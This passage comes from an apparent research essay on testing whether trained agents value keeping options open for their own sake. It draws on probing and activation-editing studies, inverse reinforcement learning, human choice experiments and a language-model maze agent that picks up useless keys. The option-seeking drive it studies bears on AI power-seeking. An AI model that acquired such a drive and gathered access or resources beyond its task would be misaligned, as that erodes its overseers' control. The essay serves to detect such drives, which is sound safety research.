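A probe can memorise its training data, so researchers test it on held-out data, here buildings that they did not use for fitting. Hewitt and Liang added a further check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word in a vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network should not encode these random labels, so any success on this control task comes from the probe. They define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

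Two other comparisons show whether training made a difference. One trains the probe on the raw observation instead of the activations. The other trains it on the activations of a network with random weights, because even an untrained network spreads its input over thousands of numbers, and a probe may find a useful combination among them by luck. The floor plan already determines how many rooms the agent can reach, so no network can add that information, and training can only make it easier to read.

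### Why decoding does not show use

A linear probe can read optionality from a network that never computes it. If the network encodes a door's values for A, B and C along separate directions in its activations, their average is also a linear function of the activations, so the probe will recover it even if the network always uses one value at a time.

A probe can also settle on a direction that the rest of the network ignores. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, many probes can be equally accurate while picking out different directions. Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, tends to pick a bad one. If the directions are uncorrelated with each other, the probe gives each of them the weight

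weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares sets λ to 0.

Suppose activity along one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the number of rooms. Activity along a second direction has a variance of only 0.0001 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.001 with the number of rooms. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second direction. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights are about 0.24 and 0.01.

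Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts symbols from a hidden process. The probe without a penalty decoded the state of that process with about 40 times less error than the best penalised probe. But when they edited the activations along each probe's direction, the unpenalised probe's edits left the network's output about 110 times further from the correct new prediction than the penalised probe's edits did. They also probed the language model Llama-2-7B for people's years of birth. Edits along the unpenalised direction left the model's answers as far from the intended year as before, while edits along the penalised direction roughly halved the error. They chose the size of the penalty by the effect of the edits, because choosing it by decoding accuracy would have favoured no penalty.

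A probe direction can affect behaviour even if it consists mostly of parts that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a language model's activations into thousands of features and ranked them in two ways, by their weight in a probe for truth and by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number that ranked high only in the probe and 1% for random features.

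### Mobility in AlphaZero

The closest anyone has come to studying optionality in this way is in chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, and its network produces both a choice of move and a value, which is an estimate of how the game will end. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) probed this network for human chess concepts, many from the scoring formula of Stockfish, a conventional chess program. One is mobility, a score for how freely a player's pieces can move compared with the opponent's.

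The probes for many concepts were more accurate on the network's layers than on the raw board. But the part of the study that bears most on motivation works in the other direction. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's value output from the concepts, using

predicted value = tanh(u₁ · material + u₂ · mobility + u₃ · king safety + …),

where tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. They fitted the weights on 100,000 positions, at many points in a training run of a million steps. Material, the balance of pieces, gained weight at about 16,000 steps. Mobility, king safety and threats gained weight from about 32,000.

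So the network came to assign higher value to positions with more freedom of movement, as one would expect if mobility is purely a means to winning. Training adjusts the value output to match the results of games, and the more mobile side tends to win more often, so an accurate forecast of the result will rise with mobility. The order of learning also makes sense, because mobility can't decide many games while the players are still giving pieces away. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik looked at games between early versions of the network and found that the one from 16,000 training steps lost because it misjudged exchanges of pieces.

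The weights also describe a correlation between the value output and Stockfish's score, so the network may be computing something else that usually accompanies mobility. To test for a bonus, one would add the actual chance of winning from each position to the formula. If mobility kept a positive weight, the network would be overrating mobile positions. One would then check whether its choice of moves showed the same error, because the actor and critic can differ, as they did in CoinRun.

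### A chess network that plays too safely

Another chess network, Leela Chess Zero, does give weight to a means of winning even when it gets in the way of winning. Leela learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, and *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) showed that it represents moves it may play later and uses them to choose its next one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations of Leela's middle layers directly into the part that outputs moves, to see which move each layer favoured. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the network's final output was a different move.

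The replacement was usually a quiet move, and the move it replaced was often a sacrifice. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the replacement. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the king and reduced the opponent's threats. They then edited the activations to reduce the influence of those threats on the network's choice of move. The edited network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way.

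When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that supplies the training target, it put an average of 93% of its weight on the winning move, so the target was not the problem. Such positions probably never came up in training, so nothing corrected the preference there. An option bonus could survive in the same way if training contained too few cases in which spare options were a waste.

However, safety is different from optionality, and a habit of quiet play would explain the result as well as a drive for safety would. The edit also did more than remove a bias. The edited network solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, and on a general set of 10,000 puzzles it gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The edit seems to have made the network more aggressive everywhere, which happens to help in puzzles.

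### Changing the plan of a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. A bad push can leave a box permanently stuck, so planning helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game without an explicit model of it. The researchers probed the agent's network for two concepts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both concepts could also take the value "never".

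The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board. Together, their predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the routes became more accurate, so the agent was apparently still working on its plan during those steps.

To test whether the plan affected the agent's behavior, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its direction for the desired move to those at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

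| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe direction | Agent's route: random direction | Box's route: probe direction | Box's route: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits sent the agent the long way round in about 30% of cases, so a researcher who saw a 30% success rate without this baseline might have mistaken disruption for control. Edits along the probe directions succeeded much more often, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan that the probes detect.

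These concepts are about what the agent will do, whereas optionality is about what it could do. One could probe the same agent for the number of boxes it can still get to a target. But Sokoban would be a poor place to test for an optionality bonus, because solving a level requires placing every box, so even an agent that cares only about solving levels has a reason to keep the boxes movable.

### Information that some agents use and others ignore

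*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) compares what a probe can read with what changes an agent's action. In each task, a string of symbols moves a hidden machine between states. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. It chooses about half of the symbols, the rest are random, and it gets a reward if the machine finishes in the right kind of state. In one task, for example, the string must end in 101, so the agent needs to track how much of that pattern is in place.

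Allchin knew the machine, and so could calculate the best achievable score, probe for the true state at every step, and predict how the agent's action should change if the state were different. Allchin then edited the activations along the direction that encoded the state and counted how often the agent switched to the predicted action.

In the seven agents that had received extra training to predict the state, the edits produced the predicted action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for edits of the same size in random directions. The results were less consistent for agents trained only on reward. Allchin trained five such agents on the 101 task, with different random starting points. The probe decoded the state well in this task, but the edits worked in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits. Two of the five agents responded no more to the edits than to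 random ones.

Agents with the same design, task and amount of training can differ in whether they use the information their networks represent. A finding about optionality in one trained agent may not hold for another, so researchers would have to test many agents.

Scores alone would not have shown whether an agent carried information about the state. On a task where the string had to end in 1000, an agent reached only 41% of the best possible score, although the probe read the state well. On a task based on product barcodes, the agent also scored badly, but the probe did hardly better than guessing. Allchin calls the first a planning gap and the second a perception gap. Similarly, an agent that fails to keep options open could fail to represent them, or could represent them but use that information badly.

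### An internal test for an option bonus

With these methods, researchers could directly test whether an agent's representation of optionality affects its choices. They would find the direction that represents optionality, change the activations along it while keeping the goal fixed and the extra options useless, and check whether the agent chooses differently.

To find the direction, researchers need a task in which the agent has to use optionality. Suppose the agent gets its goal only after choosing a door in half of the training episodes, and a light at the entrance signals which episodes these are. In those episodes, a competent agent must consider how many rooms each door leads to. Researchers can fit several probes with different penalties and keep the one whose edits best control the choice of door.

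They should try this at several depths in the network. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues trained networks to imitate agents that walked to a series of coloured places. A probe could read the current destination from the middle of the network to the last layer, but edits that changed the destination worked best near the middle. By the last layers, the network has presumably turned the destination into particular movements, so editing the destination there is too late to change them.

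For the test itself, the weights stay fixed, the goal is A from the start, and the light shows that it will not change. The hub and the corridor lead to the same rooms as before, and the route through the hub is five moves longer. The edit replaces the activity along the optionality direction for the corridor with its value from a building where the corridor leads to three rooms:

a′ = a + (v · a_source − v · a) v,

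where v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and a_source holds the activations from the other building. Because the new value comes from a real building, the edit is less likely to push the network into a condition it has never been in.

The formula from the behavioural experiment, log-odds of choosing the hub = (b + w · d − c)/τ, predicts the size of the edit's effect. With γ = 0.99, c, the value lost by taking the detour, is about 0.05. The edit reduces d, the network's representation of the hub's advantage in the share of rooms, from 2/3 to 0. Suppose τ, the randomness of the choice, is 0.02. An agent with w = 0.15 and b = 0 chooses the hub 92% of the time before the edit and 8% after it. An agent with w = 0 and b = 0.10, which has a fixed preference for hubs, chooses it 92% of the time both before and after. An agent with w = 0 and b = 0 chooses it 8% of the time both before and after.

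The same edit also has to be tried in episodes where the goal comes late, which gives four possible results:

| Choice moves when the goal comes late | Choice moves when the goal is A | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The agent uses optionality only as a means |
| Yes | Yes | The agent has an option bonus |
| No | Yes | The edit changed something other than optionality |
| No | No | The edit missed, or the agent does not use the information |

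A "no" in the top row rules out only bonuses large enough to have a noticeable effect on behavior. With w = 0.01, the edit would lower the agent's use of the hub from 10% to 8%, which is easy to miss. With a one-move detour, the same edit would lower it from 46% to 38%. Short detours are therefore better for finding small bonuses, as they were in training.

The agent in the second row may instead be ignoring the light and keeping B and C open in case its goal changes. To test this, researchers could look for the direction that encodes the state of the light and strengthen the signal that the goal is final. An agent that was hedging should then stop responding to the number of rooms, while one with an option bonus should keep responding.

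Researchers could also delete the information instead of replacing it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a way to do this called amnesic probing. Researchers remove every direction from which a probe can read a property, then compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. If the agent stopped detouring to the hub when they removed the optionality directions, but not when they removed random ones, that would support the same conclusion.

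### What could mislead the test

Optionality is correlated with value for the current goal. If the data contain equal numbers of visits to the hub and the corridor, and A, B and C are the goal equally often, the correlation between the share of reachable rooms and the value for the current goal is 0.71. A probe with access only to the current value would therefore account for half of the variation in optionality. If researchers fit the probe only on visits with A as the goal, the value is 1 in both places, so the probe can't use it to predict optionality.

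Distance is another likely confound, because states near the middle of a building tend to have more rooms within reach. In language models, the length of a solution can be a similar confound. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied models that write out long solutions to mathematics problems. They looked for the step after which the model could hardly ever still reach the right answer, which is a question about reachability. No single probe found that step more accurately than a rule based only on the solution's length. Given the same activations, one probe usually scored solutions that had become hopeless higher than wrong ones that the model could still have rescued, while another probe with different training usually scored them lower.

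In many games, optionality also correlates with survival, as it did for the empowerment maximisers that avoided lava. A probe fitted in such a game could pick out a direction that represents danger rather than optionality, and an edit along it would change the choices of any agent with a reason to stay alive. The test building should therefore contain nothing fatal, and the buildings used for fitting should vary the number of rooms while keeping distances, doors and the value for the current goal the same.

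Editing along a direction may have side effects even if the direction tracks optionality well. If the network stores the values for A, B and C separately, an edit along their average changes all three. Lowering the hub's optionality would then make A look harder to reach through the hub, and even an agent with no optionality bonus would switch to the corridor. Raising the corridor's optionality is safer, but could still make A look closer than it is. Changing only the values for B and C would be better. McGrath and colleagues describe the same difficulty in chess, where it may be impossible to change whether a player can capture the queen without also changing whether the king is in check.

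The optionality edit might also change the goal. If it doesn't, a probe for the goal should still read A afterward, and the agent should still head for A once it is through the door. Researchers can also edit the goal on purpose, as Kobayashi and colleagues did with destinations, and compare the results. If raising the corridor's optionality has the same effect on everything the agent does next as changing the goal from A to B, the optionality edit has probably altered the goal.

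When a probe fails, the network may still contain the information. It could store the information in a form that no linear probe can read, or use it in an early layer and then discard it. In AlphaZero, probes for threats and for the balance of pieces were most accurate in early layers and much less accurate in later ones. A direction that the network uses can also predict the information poorly. In the experiment with years of birth, the direction that gave the best control left 69% of the variation in the years unexplained, while the direction that was useless for control left only 7% unexplained.

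Edits can fail in the same way. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), none of 456 edits to single layers of a language-model navigator changed its move, although moving the navigator or its goal did. The model clearly used information about both positions, but probably stored it in more than one place. So if an edit leaves the agent's choice unchanged when the goal is A, that is evidence against an option bonus only if the same edit changed the agent's choices when the goal came late.

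## Behavioural tests and what they show in people

Researchers who cannot edit an agent's network, or who want to check what an edit seemed to reveal, have to infer the agent's motives from its behaviour. Psychologists have long done this with people and animals. In one experiment, people gave up part of their chance of a reward to make a choice themselves, even when the choice could not help them. How much such a result proves depends on what behaviour can reveal about motives in general.

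### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. This function is whatever the agent's choices maximise, which may differ from the reward used in training. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes several reasons why the problem has no unique answer. If the reward is the same everywhere, it is consistent with any behaviour, including the behaviour observed. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, also leaves behaviour unchanged, but this ambiguity is unimportant because it concerns only the reward's scale and zero point. The ambiguity that matters arises when two substantively different reward functions explain the agent's behaviour equally well in one environment, and observing the agent in a different environment can remove it.

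In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y just enough to pass through it when this adds no steps. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one maze, the agent goes to y when y is four steps away and x is eleven. If the agent stays wherever it arrives and its discount factor γ is 0.9, it must value y at least 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 times as much as x.

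Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could rearrange an environment at will could measure the reward of every state. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent pairs of states. The experimenter then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on the best or worst state, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. Every round halves the uncertainty, so ten rounds narrow each reward to about a thousandth of the full range. By contrast, in simulated mazes with 100 squares and rewards from 0 to 10, the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

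A single environment can even leave open whether the agent values a state for itself or for what comes after it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose partly at random, as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Take any value function v at all. They prove that exactly one reward function f gives the agent those values and the behaviour the researcher observed:

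f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where π is the observed probability of each action and λ sets how random the agent is.

Suppose λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and an agent in the example building chooses the hub door 73% of the time. The log-odds are then 1, so the two doors differ by 0.1 in total worth. If the hub and the corridor have equal value, the agent must get 0.1 more for going through the hub door. If the hub's value is 0.11 higher, the agent gets nothing extra for going through the hub door. If the hub's value is 0.5 higher, the agent must get 0.35 less for going through the hub door. All three accounts predict the same choices in this building. More observations of it would not distinguish them, since Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several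 reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data.

A second building can help. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount factors, determine such a reward function up to a constant if they differ enough in how the agent's actions affect its future. For example, moving the hub behind the other door distinguishes an attraction to the door from an attraction to what lies behind it. If the two buildings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities become large errors in the reward.

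Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to pick the environments. They observe the agent in each available environment until they have a rough estimate of the reward, then move to the one where behaviour depends most on whatever is still uncertain. Their method needed as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that the comparison methods needed. The same reasoning suggests testing an agent with detours it takes about half the time, because an agent that takes one route 98% of the time gives only about a thirteenth as much information per trial about the size of its bonus.

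### A bonus that cancels out

One kind of option bonus escapes all these tests. Let Φ be β times the share of rooms that the agent can still reach, and set Φ to 0 when the episode ends. On each move the agent receives γΦ(next) − Φ(now), which is the potential-based form that designers use to reward progress safely. In the building, Φ is β in the start room and the hub, and β/3 in the corridor. With γ = 0.9 and A as the goal, the agent receives:

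| Route | First move | Second move, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the hub | 0.9β − β = −0.1β | 0.9 · (0 − β) = −0.9β | −β |
| Through the corridor | 0.3β − β = −0.7β | 0.9 · (0 − β/3) = −0.3β | −β |

The bonus works like a loan. The agent receives more on entering the hub than on entering the corridor, and repays the difference on leaving. Over a path of N moves, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is

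γ^N · Φ(last) − Φ(first).

When Φ(last) = 0, only −Φ(first) remains. Forbes and colleagues explain that the best achievable value of each action in a state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change. The cancellation happens in every building, however long the route to the hub.

In a fixed environment, this is nearly the only way to change rewards without changing behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for partly random agents, the only other changes with no effect are to rewards on paths the agent never takes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that adding a potential and rescaling the rewards amounts to multiplying the total reward of every path by the same positive number and adding a constant that depends on the starting state.

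An agent with this bonus assigns a number to open options but never gives anything up for them. If wanting something means being disposed to act to get or keep it, the agent doesn't want options, and a negative test result is correct.

Φ must be zero at the end of the episode. Suppose instead that it has its usual value there, the agent can wait in the hub, and the episode ends after two moves. The agent then keeps 0.81β for finishing in the hub but 0.27β for finishing in A, where one room remains in reach. If β is above about 1.7, the difference exceeds the 0.9 the agent would earn for entering A, so it stays in the hub.

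### Putting a price on options

A bonus affects behaviour when the agent does not have to pay it back. Suppose the agent receives β times the share of rooms still reachable once, when it arrives at the hub or the corridor. Its goal is A and γ = 0.9. By the corridor, it gets β/3 on the first move and 0.9 for entering A on the second. If the hub is k steps further away, both the bonus and the reward come k steps later, so the agent goes to the hub only if

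0.9^k · β + 0.9^(k+1) > β/3 + 0.9.

For k = 1, this means 0.567β > 0.09, so β must exceed about 0.16. Longer detours require larger bonuses:

| Extra steps to the hub | Smallest β that makes the agent go |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 38 |
| 11 or more | none |

An agent that accepts one extra step but refuses two therefore has a β between 0.16 and 0.36. In the last row, the detour is eleven extra steps long, and discounting shrinks the hub's bonus below the corridor's, so even an agent that cared only about options would take the corridor. Refusing a detour that long therefore does not show whether an agent has a bonus.

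The number of extra steps an agent will take to reach the hub should also depend on how many rooms the hub leads to. If it led to only two of the three rooms, an agent would need a β above 0.34 to take one extra step.

### Other reasons to go to the hub

A detour measures a drive for options only if the extra options are useless and the agent can tell that they are. The agent must therefore know its goal before it picks a door, and that goal must not change afterwards.

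*Substance use and the value of control* (Giovanni and Liljeholm, 2026) shows why. Participants chose between gambling rooms where each gamble produced one of three colours. In some rooms they could pick their own gambles, which differed in the colours they tended to produce. The researchers revealed how much money each colour was worth only after a participant had chosen a room. People who had stopped using drugs or alcohol at least three months earlier preferred the rooms that gave them control, as healthy volunteers had in previous studies, but current users did not show this preference.

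But control is useful in such a game. In a simplified version with two colours, each worth a random whole number of dollars from −2 to 3, a player who can always pick the better colour earns $1.47 per gamble on average, compared with $0.50 for a player who can't. Giovanni and Liljeholm arranged the payoffs so that controllable rooms had no higher expected payoff, but the participants knew only that the values would change unpredictably. Preferring control was therefore a sensible means to an end for them, just as moving to the hub is for an agent that has yet to learn its goal.

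The hub must also offer the agent nothing to learn. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, argue that seeking control over the environment and learning how it works go together. A child who discovers that moving a stick moves other objects can later use it to fetch a toy. An agent in an unfamiliar building might similarly visit the hub to learn where its doors lead. Fixing the agent's weights is not enough to prevent this, because many networks also have a memory that lasts through an episode. The experimenter should let the agent see both routes in advance and check that it can predict where each door leads.

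Finally, the agent must have shown that it can take the corridor. One check is to lock the hub door and see how often the agent reaches A. If it gets stuck in the corridor one time in five, that route is worth 0.72, while the hub, one step further away, is worth 0.81 without any bonus.

Even with these controls, an agent can overrate choice because of errors in its estimates. Suppose the hub has three doors that all lead to A, while the corridor has one. Each door is truly worth 1, but the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the agent values the hub by its highest door estimate, that value averages about 1.085, because the highest of three estimates is usually too high. Its estimate for the corridor averages 1. With γ = 0.99, an agent relying on these average estimates would walk up to eight extra steps to reach the hub, even though it has no drive for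 options.

This error is called the optimizer's curse, and it affects Q-learning, a common method that updates each estimate using the highest estimate for the next state. The error nearly disappears when one door is clearly best. If only one of the hub's doors leads to A and the others are worth 0, errors of this size almost never make a useless door look best. A fair test should therefore make the extra options clearly worthless for the goal, as they were in the original building.

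### People who choose to choose

*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in people that meets most of these conditions. It follows a two-stage design from earlier research on rats. The participant picks one of two symbols. The "free" symbol leads to a choice between two abstract images, and the "forced" symbol leads to an image that the computer picks. Each image has a fixed chance of producing a large euro sign. Participants practised with both symbols beforehand, and the researchers told them that the chances would not change.

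In the first experiment, the better of the two free images was always exactly as good as the forced one. The 58 participants opted to choose for themselves in 64% of trials. They did so in 65% of trials when all three images paid off half the time, and in 66% when the forced image and one free image always paid off and the other free image never did.

The case with certain outcomes is the most informative. Choosing could not improve on the forced image, and it allowed mistakes. Participants got the reward in 98.9% of free trials and in every forced one. They had nothing left to discover, and their preference for choosing appeared at once and did not fade, which counts against curiosity and exploration as explanations. Most of them picked the winning image nearly every time, so they weren't choosing for the sake of variety. People also tend to like something more after choosing it, but this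 seems to happen only when the alternatives are close in value, so it probably doesn't explain the preference here. The optimizer's curse doesn't apply either, because repeated experience of certain outcomes leaves no errors in the value estimates, so taking the highest estimate doesn't overstate the value of choosing.

A second experiment, with 36 other people, put a price on the choice. The free images paid off with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 throughout, while the forced image improved:

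| Chance of reward from the forced image | Trials in which people chose to choose |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 68% |
| 0.85 | 49% |
| 0.95 | 39% |

Munuera and colleagues estimated that people were, on average, indifferent between choosing for themselves and taking the forced image when the forced image was rewarded with probability 0.88. The opportunity to choose was therefore worth about 0.13 of a reward. Even when the forced image was rewarded 95% of the time, 32 of the 36 participants still sometimes chose for themselves. They had not misjudged the odds by enough to explain this. Their average estimate of the worse free image's chance of reward was 0.35, but choosing for themselves would have sacrificed no reward only if that image had been as good as the better one.

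Participants differed widely, which the averages don't show. Munuera and colleagues fitted several learning models to each participant's choices, and some of the models added a fixed bonus to rewards earned after a free choice. Of the 41 people in the first experiment who usually preferred to choose, 33 were best fitted by a model with the bonus. About 28% of all participants also gave some weight to the worst possible outcome of a choice. Suppose such a person gives the best image a weight of 0.9 and the worst 0.1. When both free images pay off half the time, the choice is worth 0.5, the same as the forced image. When one always pays off and the other never does, the choice is worth 0.9 and the forced image 1, so the person needs a bonus above 0.1 to prefer choosing. These participants did choose less often as the gap between the images grew, although they rarely picked the wrong one.

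Participants might give up less for the chance to choose if real money were at stake. The researchers paid them 40 euros, after telling them that 10 of these depended on performing all the trials correctly, but the euro signs on the screen were not converted into money. Someone who enjoyed choosing could therefore do so without losing anything in most trials.

Rats, pigeons and monkeys have also shown a preference for choice in experiments with real food or drink as rewards. Munuera and colleagues suggest that choice may have acquired a value of its own because it was so often useful in the environments where animals evolved. A means would then have become an end, although evolution would have produced this by selecting the learners rather than by training one agent on many tasks.

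### When choosing gives less control

In the first two experiments, the free option offered two images and the forced option offered one, so people may have preferred the free option because they valued the larger set of outcomes or because they valued making the choice themselves. A third experiment separated these explanations by having the forced symbol lead to either of two images, which the computer picked at random. Every image gave a reward 75% of the time. People still chose the free option in 69% of trials. Since both options could produce two outcomes, the number of possible outcomes cannot explain this preference, but people may have valued being able to determine which one occurred.

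Munuera and colleagues then weakened participants' control. In some blocks, the computer swapped the participant's image for the other one in 15% or 30% of trials. These swaps reduce the empowerment of a choice between two images from 1 bit to 0.39 bits at 15% and 0.12 bits at 30%. A drive proportional to empowerment should therefore have lost most of its strength, but the share of free choices fell by only 2.4 and 5.4 percentage points, and the decline was not statistically significant.

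Some of their behaviour did respond to the swaps. When swaps were more common, people were less likely to return to the free option after a forced trial, but just as likely to choose it again after a free trial. Their response to rewards also depended on whether the computer had swapped their image. When the image they chose had appeared, they tended to stay with it after a reward and to switch more often after a failure. When the computer had swapped it, they mostly repeated their original choice whatever the result.

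Munuera and colleagues interpret this as an effort to maintain a sense of control. The behaviour also resembles a habit of choosing that responds only weakly to how much the choice achieves. The corresponding test for an agent would keep all the hub's doors but make them increasingly unreliable. An agent that tracked optionality would visit the hub less as its doors stopped working, while one motivated by the act of choosing would keep coming back.

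### Control in open-ended games

People have more room to pursue options in games without a set objective than in tasks with two symbols on a screen. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, who combine elements such as fire and earth to make new ones. Some of the game's 720 elements lead to far more new elements than others. For example, "human" leads to 83 and "alien" leads to one.

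Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it could produce many others. They were also more likely to continue playing after finding such elements, whereas recent successes alone made them slightly more likely to stop. The preference for productive elements vanished in a version of the game without recognisable names. People therefore seem to have used their knowledge of the world to judge which elements would be useful, which a fixed habit could not do.

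These results are equally consistent with a drive for options and an instrumental motive. A player who wants to discover as many elements as possible should favour elements that lead to many others. Brändle and colleagues had a program follow this rule with full knowledge of the game, and it made more discoveries than human players did. To isolate the drive, an experimenter would have to name one element as the final goal and see whether players still took a longer route that included making "human".

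*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared people with artificial agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. The 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played for up to 20 minutes without a score or a stated objective. The agents trained for a million steps. One type earned reward for visiting varied states, another for reaching unfamiliar ones, and a third for the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe.

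Adults reached higher empowerment than any of the trained agents. Among both adults and children, players with higher empowerment earned more achievements. Lidayan and colleagues take this as a sign that empowerment may help motivate human exploration, though they note that their sample was small.

A player's motive is hard to infer from the study's measure of empowerment. The study calculated empowerment for each state from the outcomes the player had experienced there, treated untried actions as giving little control, and added up the values for all the states. A player who tried many things for any reason would tend to get a high total. None of the agents trained on empowerment, because calculating it would have taken too much computation. Those rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states still scored higher on it than the children, so a high score can come from curiosity alone.

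### From people to trained networks

The two-symbol experiments are a better model for testing networks than the games, because the extra option was useless and the researchers varied what people had to give up for it. Much of the design is easier to carry out with a network than with people. Experimenters can stop the network from learning during the test, erase its memory between trials, and run thousands of trials without boredom affecting the results.

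Other parts of the human experiment need more care when the subject is a trained network. Munuera and colleagues could tell people that the chances would not change, but such a message may have no effect on a network, so researchers need evidence from its behaviour in other tasks that it distinguishes a final goal from one that may change. The 58 participants each had a separate history, whereas 10,000 trials with one trained network, or with copies of it, are still a sample of one. A network that always takes the action with the highest estimated value would also switch abruptly from the hub to the corridor at some length of detour, so a figure such as 64% could reflect differences between training runs without describing any single network's choices.

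The size of the human preference for having a choice cannot be used to estimate the size of a network's. The people tested had an evolved nervous system and a lifetime of experience in which having a choice had usually helped them, and some may enjoy feeling in control. An agent trained in a few thousand buildings has none of this, although language models may have picked up some human preferences from human writing.

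Studying people is also a poor way to find out where the preference for choice comes from, because experimenters cannot raise a comparison group for whom choice was never useful. They can, however, train such a group of networks.

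## Evidence from language-model agents

A language-model agent reads a description of its situation, replies with an action, reads what happened and replies again. Before it acts, the model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which people value keys, money and administrator passwords. This may lead it to favour things that open up options, even if nobody ever rewarded it for keeping options open. Researchers can't easily train a comparison model on text that leaves out people who value such things, so they mostly vary the task instead.

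### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes tests of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, in small mazes made of text symbols. The prompt explained the symbols, including K for a key and D for a door, and the model saw the whole maze before each move.

In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. In the same mazes without the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. A third kind of maze had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up this key in 67.3% of runs.

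The researchers also ran the two-path mazes without the key, and the agent reached the goal in 75.5% of runs, compared with 71.4% with it. With about 100 runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about six points, so this is weak evidence that the key made the agent worse at its task. The preference for the path with the key is clearer, because 67.3% is well above half. In the mazes without a door, 75% of the agent's wrong moves took it towards the key, but only about 3% of its moves were wrong.

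As in the example building when the goal is A, even a very weak preference can determine which of two equally good routes an agent takes. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games, and doesn't always suppress the association when the key is irrelevant. Without a door, the agent can reach the same squares whether or not it has the key, so an agent that tracked reachable squares would be indifferent to it. Learned association therefore explains the behaviour better than a drive for options does, as it did for the agents that collected surplus keys in mazes with chests.

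The experiment can't rule out that the agent has a rough drive for options and treats keys as a sign of them, or that it is being cautious in case a door appears later. To separate association from a drive for options, researchers could adapt the coloured-card test by stating in the prompt that keys open nothing, while pebbles open side rooms that the agent doesn't need.

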